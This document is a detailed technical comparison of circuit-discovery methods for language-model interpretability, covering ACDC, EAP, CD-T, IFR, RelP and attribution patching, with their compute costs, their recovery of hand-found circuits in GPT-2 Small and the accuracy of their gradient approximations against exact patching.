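| lucyfarnik and colleagues | Heads | A10; A100 for ACDC | Attribution patching: 4.1 s | 8 min, quoted | 117 |
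| Seth and colleagues | Heads and MLP blocks | Not named | CD-T: 25 s | 3,322 s | 133 |
| | | | EAP: 66 s | | 50 |
| | | | EAP-IG: 87 s | | 38 |

### How many times each method runs the model

Running times depend on the hardware and the code, so counting passes through the model is also useful. The counts below are for one batch of prompts, and every method needs more computation with more prompts.

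ACDC needs one forward pass for each edge it tests. Conmy and colleagues count 32,923 edges in GPT-2 Small, so a run takes at most about 33,000 passes. Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*, ran ACDC on ten behaviours of GPT-2 Small and counted between 3,401 and 19,940 passes. These counts are probably below the maximum because once ACDC has deleted every edge out of a component, that component can no longer affect the output, so ACDC doesn't need to test the edges into it.

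ACDC tests each edge at most once, and the number of edges grows roughly with the square of the number of components. A model with twice as many heads and MLP blocks would therefore need about four times as many passes, and each pass would be slower. Syed and colleagues overstate the problem when they write that the number of passes grows exponentially with the number of components.

EAP always takes two forward passes and one backward pass. EAP-IG with five steps takes about seven forward and five backward passes, because it runs two forward passes to store the activations and then one forward and one backward pass per step.

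RelP needs the same number of passes as EAP, since it changes only the rules for the backward pass. Rezaei Jafari and colleagues compare it with integrated gradients at 10 steps, on circuits of learned features in Pythia-70M, a small language model. They argue from pass counts and give no running times. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so RelP takes the equivalent of about four forward passes and the 10 steps take at least 30. Integrated gradients should therefore take at least seven times as much compute as RelP, but RelP should save nothing over ordinary attribution patching.

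IFR needs one forward pass and no backward pass, and the rest of its work is comparing vectors. Each head produces one vector for every pair of a token and a token it can attend to. The example sentence about Mary and John has 14 tokens, which gives 105 vectors per head and 15,120 for all 144 heads. IFR only has to compare the vectors that lead into parts of the route it has already kept, and each comparison takes much less compute than running the model.

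### What "single pass" means for CD-T

IFR needs only one forward pass to find a whole circuit, as Ferrando and Voita say. In CD-T, a single pass performs only one decomposition, which scores one source head. Hsu and colleagues estimate that each decomposition takes about as much computation as a forward pass and less than three times the memory. It can take less computation, because the layers before the source don't have to be rerun and the layers after the last target don't have to be run at all.

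The full search needs one decomposition for every source head in every round. For GPT-2 Small:

1. In the first round the target is the model's output, and all 144 heads are possible sources. This takes 144 decompositions.
2. In the second round the targets are the heads just selected. If the latest of them is in layer 11, the possible sources are the 132 heads in layers 0 to 10.
3. Each further round loses at least one more layer. Three rounds take at most 144 + 132 + 120 = 396 decompositions.
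4. If the search went back one layer at a time all the way to layer 0, it would take 12 rounds and 936 decompositions.

Pruning adds some ordinary forward passes. If a round selects the top 10% of heads, or about 14, checking each once takes about 14 passes. The search also needs each head's average activation, which researchers can compute once and reuse.

Even 936 is far below 32,923, but the two numbers aren't directly comparable because CD-T scores heads and ACDC tests edges. Patching each of the 144 heads directly would also take 144 forward passes, so CD-T's first round saves no passes over the exact measurement. Most of its advantage over ACDC comes from searching over heads, which a patching method could also do.

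This makes ACDC's reported runtime of "hours" hard to explain. Hsu and colleagues say they used node-level patching for both baselines, to match CD-T. If ACDC had tested each head once, it should also have finished in seconds. They probably ran ACDC's usual edge search and then checked which heads remained in the circuit.

CD-T is also easier to run in parallel than ACDC. The decompositions within a round do not depend on each other, so a GPU can process several at once. In ACDC, each test depends on whether ACDC deleted the previous edge.

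### Splitting heads by token position

A head may matter at only some tokens, so scoring it separately at each position gives a more precise circuit but multiplies the number of sources. With 14 tokens, CD-T's first round rises from 144 decompositions to 2,016, and the maximum total over 12 rounds rises from 936 to 13,104. ACDC would have at least 14 times as many edges to test, or about 461,000. Hsu and colleagues call this impractical, and they present the ability to find circuits of heads at specific positions as one of CD-T's main advantages.

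| Method | Passes for GPT-2 Small | With 14 token positions scored separately |
|---|---|---|
| ACDC | Up to 32,923 forward | Up to about 461,000 forward |
| CD-T | 144 decompositions in round one, at most 936 in all | 2,016 in round one, at most 13,104 in all |
| EAP and RelP | 2 forward, 1 backward | The same |
| EAP-IG, five steps | About 7 forward, 5 backward | The same |
| IFR | 1 forward | Already separate |

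EAP can score each position separately without any more passes, because the stored activations and gradients have a value at every position and the scores can be kept separate instead of added up. Hsu and colleagues say that EAP does not support this, which is true of the version they tested but not of the method in general.

The same holds for even smaller units. When Seth and colleagues ran EAP on Llama-3.2-1B, discovery took 82 seconds with 528 heads and MLP blocks, and 77 seconds with 1,179,648 individual channels and neurons. CD-T would need a separate decomposition for each channel and neuron, so the gradient methods should be much faster at this level of detail.

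### Why ACDC takes minutes in one paper and hours in another

The reported times for one run of ACDC range from 8 minutes to hours, and several choices affect them:

- **The number of examples.** The 8-minute run used 50 examples. Seth and colleagues used 256, about five times as many, and their run took about seven times as long. The extra examples could account for most of the difference.
- **The tolerance.** A smaller tolerance leaves more components connected to the output, so there are more edges to test.
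- **The task.** Among the behaviours in Khadka's comparison, docstring completion took nearly six times as many passes as completing acronyms.
- **The graph.** If each head had a single input instead of separate query, key and value inputs, GPT-2 Small would have only about 11,600 edges.
- **The hardware and code.** If ACDC tested all 32,923 edges in 8 minutes, each test would take about 0.015 seconds. A two-hour run would allow 0.22 seconds per test, which is plausible for a slower implementation or a larger batch.

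A ROC curve for ACDC also needs many runs, one for each tolerance, while EAP produces its whole ranking in one run. Twenty ACDC runs of 8 minutes each would take 2 hours and 40 minutes. But Hsu and colleagues report the average time per run, so repeated runs don't explain why their times are in hours.

### Is CD-T faster than EAP?

The two direct comparisons of CD-T and EAP disagree slightly. Hsu and colleagues found similar times, while in CircuitKIT CD-T was 2.6 times faster than EAP. The pass counts instead suggest that EAP should be faster, since it runs the model three times and CD-T needs at least 144 decompositions.

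Fixed overhead, such as building the graph, probably accounts for much of the CircuitKIT times. CD-T took 25 seconds, so if evaluation takes about the same time for every circuit, it accounts for at most 25 of EAP's 66 seconds. EAP therefore spent at least 41 seconds on work other than evaluation, which is a long time for three passes per batch through a model as small as GPT-2 Small. Model size also made little difference. Llama-3.2-1B has roughly ten times as many parameters as GPT-2 Small, but its 82 seconds is only a quarter more than EAP's time on the smaller model.

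Seth and colleagues also wrote their own version of CD-T. They describe it as attributing the prediction to source components, which sounds more like the first round of the search than the full loop. I don't take their result as evidence that CD-T needs less computation than EAP.

On GPT-2 Small, the choice hardly matters, because either method finishes in about a minute or less. EAP should be faster in larger models, because it still needs only three passes, while CD-T needs more decompositions as the number of heads grows and each one takes longer.

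### What ACDC's extra passes buy

ACDC's extra passes can produce much smaller circuits. Khadka compared ACDC with EAP-IG in a study that trained a reinforcement learning agent to find circuits. Khadka ran both methods on GPT-2 Small with 20 pairs of prompts per behaviour, looking for the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.9. Faithfulness here is based on KL divergence. It is 1 when the circuit's predictions match the full model's and 0 when they are as far off as those of a model with every edge cut.

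Khadka tried three tolerances for ACDC. For EAP-IG, Khadka computed one set of scores from the logit difference and another from KL divergence, then selected edges from each with the method's greedy search. The table gives the smaller of the two EAP-IG circuits.

| Behaviour | ACDC passes | ACDC edges | EAP-IG edges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gendered pronouns | 4,155 | 67 | 100 |
| Greater-than | 4,383 | 84 | 100 |
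| Acronyms | 3,401 | 103 | 100 |
| Simple syllogism | 7,682 | 108 | Missed 0.9 even with 3,000 |
| Opposite syllogism | 9,782 | 155 | 2,000 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 6,590 | 163 | 700 |
| IOI | 11,918 | 211 | 1,000 |
| Multiple choice | 9,599 | 217 | 2,000 |
| Docstring | 19,940 | 502 | 2,000 |
| Country–capital | 5,171 | Missed 0.9 (0.72 with 113) | 3,000 |

ACDC found the smaller circuit for eight of the ten behaviours. On IOI, its circuit had about a fifth as many edges as EAP-IG's, which leaves far fewer edges to interpret. On Greater-than, pronouns and acronyms, ACDC's thousands of extra passes made the circuit little or no smaller. All the EAP-IG sizes are multiples of 100, so slightly smaller EAP-IG circuits may also have passed.

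The comparison somewhat favours ACDC, because ACDC deletes edges according to their effect on KL divergence and Khadka then judges the circuits by KL divergence. But computing EAP-IG's scores from KL divergence did not remove the gap, and on IOI it increased the circuit from 1,000 edges to 1,500. ACDC's failure on country–capital, where the model has to name a country's capital, may be due to tolerances that were too large. A smaller tolerance would have kept more edges, and the circuit might then have reached 0.9.

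Khadka did not test CD-T, IFR or RelP, so the comparison cannot show whether they also produce larger circuits than ACDC. Other papers have similar gaps because patching takes so much computation. Hsu and colleagues left ACDC out of their comparison of faithfulness at different circuit sizes because scoring the individual heads with it would have taken hours. Syed and colleagues used exact patching on every edge only in the small docstring model, since doing so in GPT-2 Small would have taken too much computation.

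Running EAP first and then ACDC on the remaining edges gives some of ACDC's benefit with less computation. If EAP kept 3,000 edges, ACDC would need at most 3,000 passes, less than a tenth of the maximum for the full graph. Syed and colleagues tried this combination on the docstring task and recovered the reference circuit better than with EAP alone. The saving depends on how many edges EAP removes, and ACDC cannot restore any of them.

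## Do they recover the attention heads that people found by hand?

Researchers usually check a new circuit discovery method by running it on tasks with a reference circuit and measuring how much of that circuit it finds. ACDC, EAP and CD-T all do fairly well in the papers that introduced them, and CD-T has the highest published score, an average ROC AUC of 97% over three tasks. But in an independent test in 2026, CD-T's 15 top-ranked components for IOI included none of 15 well-known IOI heads, while EAP's top 15 included nine. CD-T's two results differ partly because the tests counted different things, but the published details don't fully explain the difference.

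### ACDC and EAP

The best-known early result is for the Greater-than task. Conmy and colleagues report that ACDC kept 68 of about 32,000 edges in GPT-2 Small, and that all 68 belong to the hand-found circuit (100% precision). These edges covered all five types of component in that circuit. But the circuit has 262 edges in the paper's version, so ACDC found only 26% of them (26% recall).

Their main IOI run was similar. With a tolerance of 0.0575, ACDC selected nine of the 26 reference heads and no others, a recall of 0.35. Conmy and colleagues say in one place that the nine include previous-token heads and in another that they don't. With a much smaller tolerance of 0.00398, ACDC kept 443 edges. These connected the previous-token heads and both negative name movers, but also several heads outside the reference circuit, such as 9.2 and 11.11.

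Conmy and colleagues also computed AUCs over many tolerances. The table shows how well ACDC recovered the reference edges under three settings.

| What ACDC measures | Replacement activations | Docstring | Greater-than | IOI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | Counterfactual | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Task score | Counterfactual | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.59 |
| KL divergence | Zeros | 0.91 | 0.70 | 0.54 |

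On IOI and Greater-than, changing the setting can reduce a good result to near chance. The 68-edge run used the task score, which has an AUC of only 0.46 on Greater-than. That is below the 0.5 expected by chance, partly because of how Conmy and colleagues drew the curve. ACDC doesn't rank edges, so they had to join the results of separate runs, using steps that assume the worst possible result for any circuit in between. If the only two runs were the 68-edge circuit and the full model, the AUC would be 0.26, even though every edge that ACDC selected was correct.

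EAP ranks all the edges, so its curve has no such gaps. When Syed and colleagues compared it with ACDC on the same three tasks, EAP had the highest AUC on two and ACDC with KL divergence had the highest on the third. They conclude that EAP outperforms all earlier methods, which is reasonable if speed counts, but leading on two of three tasks is weak evidence that it is more accurate.

Syed and colleagues also grouped EAP's IOI scores by the class of head that each edge starts from. Corrupting edges from the name movers was mostly estimated to lower the logit difference, and corrupting those from the negative name movers to raise it. The scores for previous-token, duplicate-token, induction and S-inhibition heads clustered around zero. So EAP is best at picking out heads that write almost directly to the logits, including the negative name movers. Only six edges outside the reference circuit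 had an estimated effect larger than 0.25.

### How CD-T reached 97%

Hsu and colleagues introduced CD-T in July 2024 and compared it with EAP and ACDC on the same tasks. They scored only attention heads and varied CD-T's cut-off, which in GPT-2 Small meant keeping between one and 14 heads per round. EAP did slightly worse than CD-T on Greater-than and IOI, and ACDC was no better than the other methods on any task. Hsu and colleagues plot the AUC for each task but give a figure only for CD-T's average, so the size of its lead is unclear.

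An AUC of 0.97 on IOI would be impressive. There are 26 × 118 = 3,068 pairs of a reference head and a non-reference head, and CD-T would have to rank the reference head higher in all but about 92 of them. Ranking even one reference head below all 118 non-reference heads would lower the AUC by about 0.04, so CD-T could not reach 0.97 if it completely missed any of the 26.

The 97% also depends on how Hsu and colleagues completed the curve, because CD-T does not rank the heads it leaves out at the loosest cut-off. If the loosest run found 24 of the 26 reference heads and no others, the AUC would be 0.92 with the cautious steps that Conmy and colleagues use, and 0.96 with a straight line to the end of the curve. Hsu and colleagues do not say which they used.

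This makes it hard to compare the 97% with AUCs from other papers. When Conmy and colleagues scored nodes instead of edges, ACDC's AUCs were 0.95 for docstring completion, 0.89 for Greater-than and 0.88 for IOI, an average of 0.91. But they counted MLP blocks as nodes, and Hsu and colleagues left those out.

The IOI reference list from Hsu and colleagues includes head 11.0, which is almost certainly a misprint for the negative name mover 11.10. Elsewhere they correctly name 11.10 as a head that CD-T found. If the error was also in their code, it probably made CD-T look worse than it was. A perfect ranking that put 11.10 first and 11.0 last would score 0.95 against the printed list.

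### Which IOI heads CD-T found

Hsu and colleagues also looked at which classes of IOI heads CD-T finds. After the first round, they chose the targets and token positions using the original human analysis of the circuit instead of their automatic search. This tests whether CD-T can identify the heads when researchers already know where to look, which is easier than finding them unaided.

| Class | Found by CD-T | Not named as found |
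|---|---|---|
| Name mover | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | |
| Negative name mover | 10.7, 11.10 | |
| Backup name mover | 10.2, 10.6, 10.10 | 9.0, 9.7, 10.1, 11.2, 11.9 |
| S-inhibition | 7.3, 7.9, 8.10 | 8.6 |
| Induction | 5.5, 5.8, 5.9 | 6.9 |
| Duplicate-token | 3.0 | 0.1, 0.10 |
| Previous-token | 2.2, 4.11 | |

This adds up to 17 of the 26 heads, a recall of 0.65. The analysis went backwards through the circuit:

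1. With the model's output as the target, CD-T found all the name movers, both negative name movers and three of the backup heads.
2. With the name movers as the target, it found three S-inhibition heads at the end of the sentence. A few heads outside the class also looked relevant there.
3. With the S-inhibition heads as the target, it found three induction heads at the second "John", along with the duplicate-token head 3.0. It gave a high score to head 5.10, which is not in the reference circuit, instead of the fourth induction head, 6.9.
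4. With the induction heads as the target, head 3.0 scored so high at the second "John" that it mostly drowned out the other two duplicate-token heads.
5. At the token after the first "John", CD-T found the previous-token head 4.11. The other one, 2.2, was also near the top, but so were some heads outside the reference circuit.

Hsu and colleagues read these results off heat maps, so 17 may be too low. A very high score for head 3.0 makes heads 0.1 and 0.10 hard to see, but they could still rank second and third. If so, a search that keeps the top 10% of heads would select all three.

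CD-T found three of the four S-inhibition heads, at least when Hsu and colleagues used the name movers as its target and looked only at the end of the sentence. This is better than CD-T's equations might suggest, since they leave out most of a head's effect on where other heads attend.

Hsu and colleagues attribute CD-T's high AUC to its ability to find negative and backup name movers, which they say other algorithms struggle to find. This is a fair criticism of ACDC, which finds the negative name movers only at very small tolerances. It is less convincing for EAP, since Syed and colleagues found that EAP gives edges from negative name movers clearly non-zero scores. CD-T found only three of the eight backup heads, and two of those (10.6 and 10.10) behave much like ordinary name movers. Hsu and colleagues don't list which backup heads EAP found, so we can't check whether CD-T did better on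 them.

### CD-T and ACDC on docstring completion

For docstring completion, Hsu and colleagues list nine different heads in CD-T's final circuit (the list has ten entries, but 1.4 appears twice). Conmy and colleagues give the six heads that ACDC found with a tolerance of 0.095. The table compares both circuits with the eight reference heads and the three that the human analysts added later.

| Heads | In the hand-found circuit? | ACDC | CD-T |
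|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 1.4, 3.0, 3.6 | Yes | Found | Found |
| 1.2 | Yes | Missed | Found |
| 2.0 | Yes | Found | Missed |
| 0.2, 0.4 | Yes | Missed | Missed |
| 1.0 | Added later | Found | Found |
| 0.1, 2.3 | Added later | Missed | Found |
| 0.0 | No | Not selected | Selected |

Each method found five of the eight reference heads, but ACDC's Jaccard overlap with them is higher (0.56 against 0.42 for CD-T) because it selected fewer other heads. CD-T has the higher overlap when the reference is the augmented circuit, which includes three heads added later. It found eight of those 11 heads, with an overlap of 0.67, while ACDC found six, with an overlap of 0.55.

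Neither method found heads 0.2 and 0.4. Conmy and colleagues argue that these two heads don't matter on the docstring prompts and that the human analysts only added them manually. CD-T's result supports this, since CD-T uses a different kind of calculation and also left them out. Excluding those two heads, each method found five out of six. ACDC also found the sixth, 1.2, when Conmy and colleagues lowered the tolerance to 0.005.

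CD-T may have found one more head than the list shows. Hsu and colleagues say that its circuit contains 31.3% of the model's 32 heads, or ten, but the list has only nine different heads because 1.4 appears twice. The second 1.4 could be a misprint for a tenth head, in which case CD-T might have found six of the eight reference heads. Hsu and colleagues may instead have counted 1.4 twice because it does two different jobs at two positions in the hand-found circuit, although they say they did not split their circuit by position.

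The nine listed heads also don't fit well with an AUC of 0.97 on this task. They include five of the eight reference heads and four of the 24 others. The highest possible AUC for a ROC curve through that point is 0.94, which requires ranking the five reference heads first, then the four others, then the remaining three reference heads. The AUCs for IOI and Greater-than would then have to average almost 0.99 for the average over the three tasks to be 0.97. This doesn't prove an error, because the listed circuit may not lie on the curve. Hsu and colleagues chose it for its faithfulness, and another run may have matched the reference heads better.

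On the Greater-than task, CD-T's circuit contains eight heads (5.5% of the total), the same number as the reference circuit. Hsu and colleagues do not list these heads, so the overlap between the two circuits is unknown.

### IFR and the choice of contrast prompt

Ferrando and Voita report how often each head appears in the IFR routes for a set of prompts, rather than a recall or an AUC. On IOI, the routes consist largely of heads from the reference circuit, plus the generic heads that disappear when Ferrando and Voita subtract the results for prompts with three unrelated names.

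This subtraction also makes the previous-token heads, which are part of the reference circuit, look unimportant, because they matter on both kinds of prompt. They aren't specific to IOI, since recording which word came before is useful in almost any sentence, but the IOI circuit still needs them. Researchers using IFR therefore have to either accept some generic heads or lose the previous-token heads too.

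On Greater-than, the heads from the reference circuit are among the most active on the original prompts. But they are about equally active when the start year ends in 01, so subtracting the activity on those prompts removes most of the evidence for them. The heads remain detectable when the subtracted activity comes from prompts with a start year ending in 00.

The 01 result is compatible with the original Greater-than study, which used the 01 prompts as its counterfactuals, although Ferrando and Voita say the two contradict each other. A head can be equally active on both prompts while copying "32" in one and "01" in the other. IFR's comparison misses this difference because it only measures how often the head is active, whereas patching detects it because it replaces what the head writes. The 01 prompts are therefore a bad baseline for IFR but can still work for patching. Ferrando and Voita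 are right that the choice of contrast prompt affects which heads a method reports.

### An independent test in which CD-T found none of the heads

Seth and colleagues tested six methods on IOI with their CircuitKIT library. They used each method to score the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 Small, then compared the 15 highest-scoring components with 15 "canonical" IOI heads. The six methods include EAP-GP, a version of EAP-IG that adapts the path along which it averages gradients, and IBCircuit, which trains a mask that determines which components to keep.

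| Method | Canonical heads in its top 15 | Jaccard overlap |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-GP | 10 | 0.50 |
| EAP | 9 | 0.43 |
| EAP-IG | 9 | 0.43 |
| IBCircuit | 5 | 0.20 |
| ACDC | 2 | 0.07 |
| CD-T | 0 | 0.00 |

A random choice of 15 from the model's 156 heads and MLP blocks would include 1.4 canonical heads on average, so ACDC's score was close to chance. In the run by Conmy and colleagues, by contrast, all nine of ACDC's heads were correct. Seth and colleagues attribute the low score to their test, which converts ACDC's set of edges into a fixed number of components. ACDC filled most of its 15 places with a whole row of heads from layer 10. Because the test can make a method look much worse than it does elsewhere, CD-T's zero also needs checking.

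The results come from one run per method. CD-T's circuit performed well when Seth and colleagues tested it on the task itself, so the components it ranked highly were at least somewhat useful.

### Why do the two CD-T results differ?

The clearest difference is that Seth and colleagues included MLP blocks as candidates alongside heads. CD-T filled 12 of its 15 places with MLP blocks, which is every MLP block in GPT-2 Small, while EAP used only one place on an MLP block. The canonical list contains only heads, so at most three of CD-T's selections could match it. CD-T's selection of so many MLP blocks accounts for most of the gap between it and EAP.

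GPT-2 Small can't do the task without its MLP blocks, so CD-T may have been right to select them. But it ranked all 12 above almost every head, which suggests that its scores partly reflect the size of a component's output. Ferrando and Voita noticed a similar pattern in IFR, where MLP blocks generally score higher than heads because each head is only a small part of an attention block, while IFR scores an MLP block as a whole. The same thing may be happening in CD-T, but nobody tested it in these comparisons.

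CD-T's three remaining places went to heads outside the canonical list, and MLP blocks don't explain why. If CD-T ranked heads as well as an AUC of 0.97 implies, its top three heads should nearly always be on that list.

The list of 15 canonical heads leaves out 11 of the 26 reference heads. The classes that Seth and colleagues name do not include the negative name movers. The list must also leave out several backup heads, because ACDC's top 15 in their results contained every head in layer 10 but only two canonical heads. At most two canonical heads can therefore be in that layer, where the full reference circuit has one name mover, four backup heads and one negative name mover.

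This matters because CD-T tends to find these heads. At least four of the eight heads that Hsu and colleagues found in their first round would not count as canonical: the two negative name movers and at least two of the three backup heads. So CD-T's three heads may still be in the full reference circuit, even though none is on the shorter list. The two tests did use different lists, but it is not known how much this lowered CD-T's score.

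Hsu and colleagues normalise the scores by dividing each one by the average for its layer, and Seth and colleagues don't mention doing so. This could change which heads CD-T ranks highest, but it can't explain why an MLP block outranks the heads in its own layer, because dividing every score in a layer by the same number doesn't change their order. For example, if each of the 12 heads in a layer scores 1 and the MLP block scores 30, the average is 3.2. Dividing by it gives each head 0.3 and the MLP block 9.3. If every layer looked like this, the MLP blocks would take the top 12 places with or without the normalisation. The normalisation would help more if it used separate averages for heads and MLP blocks.

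The CircuitKIT version of CD-T may run only the first round of the search, though this is a guess from its description. A single round would probably miss many of the circuit's early heads, such as the duplicate-token and induction heads. But Hsu and colleagues found all three name movers in their first round, so running only one round can't by itself explain a score of zero.

Seth and colleagues document two approximations in their implementation of CD-T, one for rotary position embeddings, which encode token positions, and one for gated MLP blocks. GPT-2 Small has neither component, so these approximations can't be the cause.

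A more likely cause is how the new version splits a component's output at the start. Hsu and colleagues treat a head's deviation from its average on prompts with three unrelated names as the relevant part. Seth and colleagues say that CD-T needs only the original prompts. If their version uses no contrasting prompts, the relevant part may include a lot of processing that would happen in any sentence, a problem IFR has with generic heads when researchers don't subtract a contrast prompt. This could explain both the high scores for MLP blocks and the absence of the name movers, but Seth and colleagues don't describe how they split the activations, so this too is conjecture.

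To measure how much of the gap comes from the MLP blocks, one could run the original CD-T code on heads alone and then with MLP blocks included, using the same prompts and the full list of 26 heads. Running the CircuitKIT version on heads alone would then show whether the two implementations rank the heads differently.

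## How closely do fast scores track the exact effect of patching?

For a single component, the effect measured by activation patching is a more exact standard than hand-found circuits, whose use as a standard is disputed. Attribution patching and RelP both estimate this effect. Attribution patching applies EAP's formula to components instead of edges, and its plain gradient usually gives good estimates for attention outputs but bad ones for MLP outputs and the residual stream. RelP does much better on those last two, at least on IOI.

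### RelP and attribution patching on IOI

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues built 100 pairs of IOI prompts from three sentence templates. The prompts in each pair are identical except that the subject and the indirect object are swapped. They patched the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs of eight models and measured the effect on the task score, which is the logit difference. They then calculated the Pearson correlation between these effects and each method's scores. A correlation of 1 means a perfect increasing linear relationship, and 0 means no linear relationship.

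| Model | MLP: gradient | RelP | Attention: gradient | RelP | Residual stream: gradient | RelP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 0.195 | 0.992 | 0.979 | 0.962 | 0.753 | 0.968 |
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.551 | 0.993 | 0.961 | 0.982 | 0.671 | 0.884 |
| GPT-2 Large | 0.006 | 0.956 | 0.461 | 0.965 | 0.740 | 0.853 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.507 | 0.967 | 0.981 | 0.986 | 0.728 | 0.898 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.501 | 0.948 | 0.879 | 0.903 | 0.695 | 0.874 |
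| Qwen2-0.5B | 0.717 | 0.981 | 0.933 | 0.965 | 0.684 | 0.922 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.471 | 0.622 | 0.395 | 0.569 | 0.230 | 0.549 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.910 | 0.952 | 0.942 | 0.956 | 0.391 | 0.769 |

RelP's scores correlated better with the exact effect of patching than the gradient-based method's in 23 of the 24 comparisons. The exception was attention outputs in GPT-2 Small, the model used in most circuit research. For MLP outputs, the average correlation over the eight models was 0.93 with RelP and 0.48 with the gradient-based method. For attention outputs, the two methods differed by at most 0.03 in six models, because the gradient was already accurate there.

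Both methods did worst on Qwen2-7B, the largest model. RelP's correlations there mean its scores explain only 30% to 39% of the variance in the measured effects. Model size may be the reason, but one large model isn't enough to tell. Architecture alone can't be the reason, since RelP's correlations were at least 0.92 on the smaller Qwen2 model.

Pearson correlation depends heavily on the few largest effects, so it can be as low as 0.006 even if the gradient estimates most MLP blocks well. Suppose five components have effects of 10, 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a method scores the last four perfectly but gives the first one 0. The correlation is −0.45. If the method instead scores the first one correctly and reverses the order of the other four, the correlation is 0.8. In GPT-2, the gradient's estimates are particularly unreliable for the first MLP block.

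Correlation is also unaffected by scale. In the example y = x × x, RelP gave x a score of 6 when the true effect was 8, which is a quarter too low. If every score were a quarter too low, the correlation would still be 1.

The experiment covers one task with short, nearly identical sentences. It also seems to score whole attention and MLP blocks, while most circuits found by hand consist of individual heads. RelP requires choosing rules for each architecture, and Rezaei Jafari and colleagues suggest that better rules for attention might improve the results.

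No one seems to have run a comparable test on CD-T or IFR, or to have independently replicated RelP's correlations. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses RelP to find neurons for subject–verb agreement, but treats the RelP scores as hypotheses about which neurons matter.

### Accuracy on edges and in other models

Syed and colleagues compared EAP's edge scores with exact patching on the docstring task and found an R² of 0.27, or a correlation of about 0.52. The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.53, so they concluded that EAP overestimates effects by about a factor of two. But the slope of an ordinary least-squares line is the correlation multiplied by the ratio of the two standard deviations, so the standard deviations here must be almost equal. The slope is low mainly because the scores are noisy, so it doesn't really support their conclusion.

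EAP nevertheless recovered hand-found circuits about as well as ACDC did. Choosing edges evidently takes less accuracy than measuring their effects.

The accuracy of the gradient approximation also depends on the model. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) compared attribution patching with exact patching in two models that control robots. The correlation was 0.946 in GR00T N1.7 but only 0.097 in π0.5, even without the prompt changes that involved directions.

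### Where the gradient goes wrong

The gradient describes the effect of a small change, but patching often makes a large one. Nanda's *Attribution Patching*, which introduced the method, reports that the approximation is decent for small activations such as head outputs and bad for large ones such as the residual stream. The errors have several causes, and RelP addresses only some of them.

**Layer normalisation** divides the residual stream by a measure of its size. A stream of (3, 4) has length 5, so its first entry becomes 0.6. Patching the stream to (−3, 4) keeps the length at 5 and changes the entry to −0.6, a drop of 1.2. The gradient estimate is a drop of only 0.77, because at first a smaller entry also makes the vector shorter, which partly cancels the change. RelP holds the divisor at 5 and gives the correct drop of 1.2. RelP's estimate is accurate as long as both prompts produce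 streams of similar length, which is likely when they differ only in the order of two names. A single head's output is a small part of the stream, so patching it usually causes a much smaller error.

Rezaei Jafari and colleagues, citing Nanda, explain that the first MLP block of GPT-2 Small acts as an extension of the token embedding. Patching its output is therefore a bit like swapping the word itself. So the gradient may fail here for the same reason it does on the edges from the embeddings, where Syed and colleagues found their worst estimates.

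**Activation functions** can have zero slope at an input where a larger change would still affect the output. GELU, the function in GPT-2's MLP blocks, is flat at an input of about −0.75. Moving the input to 2 raises the output by 2.12, but the gradient predicts almost no change. RelP freezes the gate, the factor that multiplies the input, at its current value of 0.23. It therefore predicts an increase of 0.62, which is too low but large enough that the neuron no longer looks irrelevant.

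In GPT-2, RelP freezes only the divisor and the gate, so the whole improvement must come from these two rules, but Rezaei Jafari and colleagues don't report results for each rule separately.

Gradient-based scores can also miss large effects when **attention is saturated**, meaning that a head puts nearly all its weight on one token. Small changes to the head's query or key then barely affect that weight. Suppose a head attends to only two tokens and one scores 8 points higher, which gives it a weight of 0.9997. A patch that lowers the higher score by 10 points reduces the weight to 0.12, but the gradient predicts a drop of only 0.003.

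Freezing the attention weights would make this worse, because the predicted drop would be zero. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) instead recalculate the weights with the patched query or key and use the gradient only for the rest of the model. This takes less compute than two extra forward passes. In Pythia-12B, it fixed many of the cases where attribution patching had missed an important query or key.

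Freezing the attention weights may still cause little error where they carry little of the effect. In *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026), patching a whole internal state kept 0.90 of its effect when the attention weights were frozen. The RelP experiment did not freeze the weights, so it can't show whether this holds on IOI.

Cancellation can hide a component's effect even when each part of the estimate is nearly right. If a component raises the score by 10 directly and lowers it by 9 through later layers, its total effect is 1. An estimate that overstates the indirect part by 10% gives 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, a tenth of the true effect. To reduce this error, Kramár and colleagues block the gradient through one layer at a time and average the absolute values of the estimates. This takes one extra backward pass per layer. They found less benefit when averaging over many prompts, because the cancellation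 tends to be specific to one prompt.

### Adding the second derivative

The most direct reply from the patching side is to keep the gradient and correct it. Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, add the next term of the Taylor series:

corrected score = δ · g + ½ δᵀHδ

The corrected estimate is gᵀδ + ½δᵀHδ, where δ is the change in the activation, g is the gradient of the task score and H is the matrix of its second derivatives. For y = x × x, when x falls from 3 to 1, the first term is 6 × (−2) = −12 and the second is ½ × 2 × 4 = 4. Their sum is −8, which is the exact effect. For larger changes, the method splits the patch into several steps and corrects each one.

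They argue that most of the error comes from how the rest of the network responds to a patch, not from the component's own activation function. For MLP neurons, the curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times the local curvature, and the two were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.04). Correcting the estimates with local curvature alone gave errors above 750%. Fixes aimed at particular operations can still help. In a small test on Pythia-410M, the fixes from Kramár and colleagues reduced the error on attention heads from 4.4% to 2.9%, while the second-order correction reduced it to 1.0%.

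The main experiment covers 14 combinations of model and task, with models of up to 9 billion parameters. Zhang and Wang swapped the names for IOI, and replaced one token with a random one for Greater-than and factual completion. They measured the average error over the five heads with the largest true effects, divided by the range of true effects. The table shows ten of the combinations.

| Task | Model | Gradient | One-step correction | Five-step correction |
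|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | GPT-2 Small | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% |
| IOI | Pythia-410M | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% |
| IOI | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 14.8% | 5.7% | 2.9% |
| IOI | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 Small | 44.1% | 33.8% | 23.3% |
| Greater-than | Llama-3.1-8B | 19.5% | 7.8% | 6.5% |
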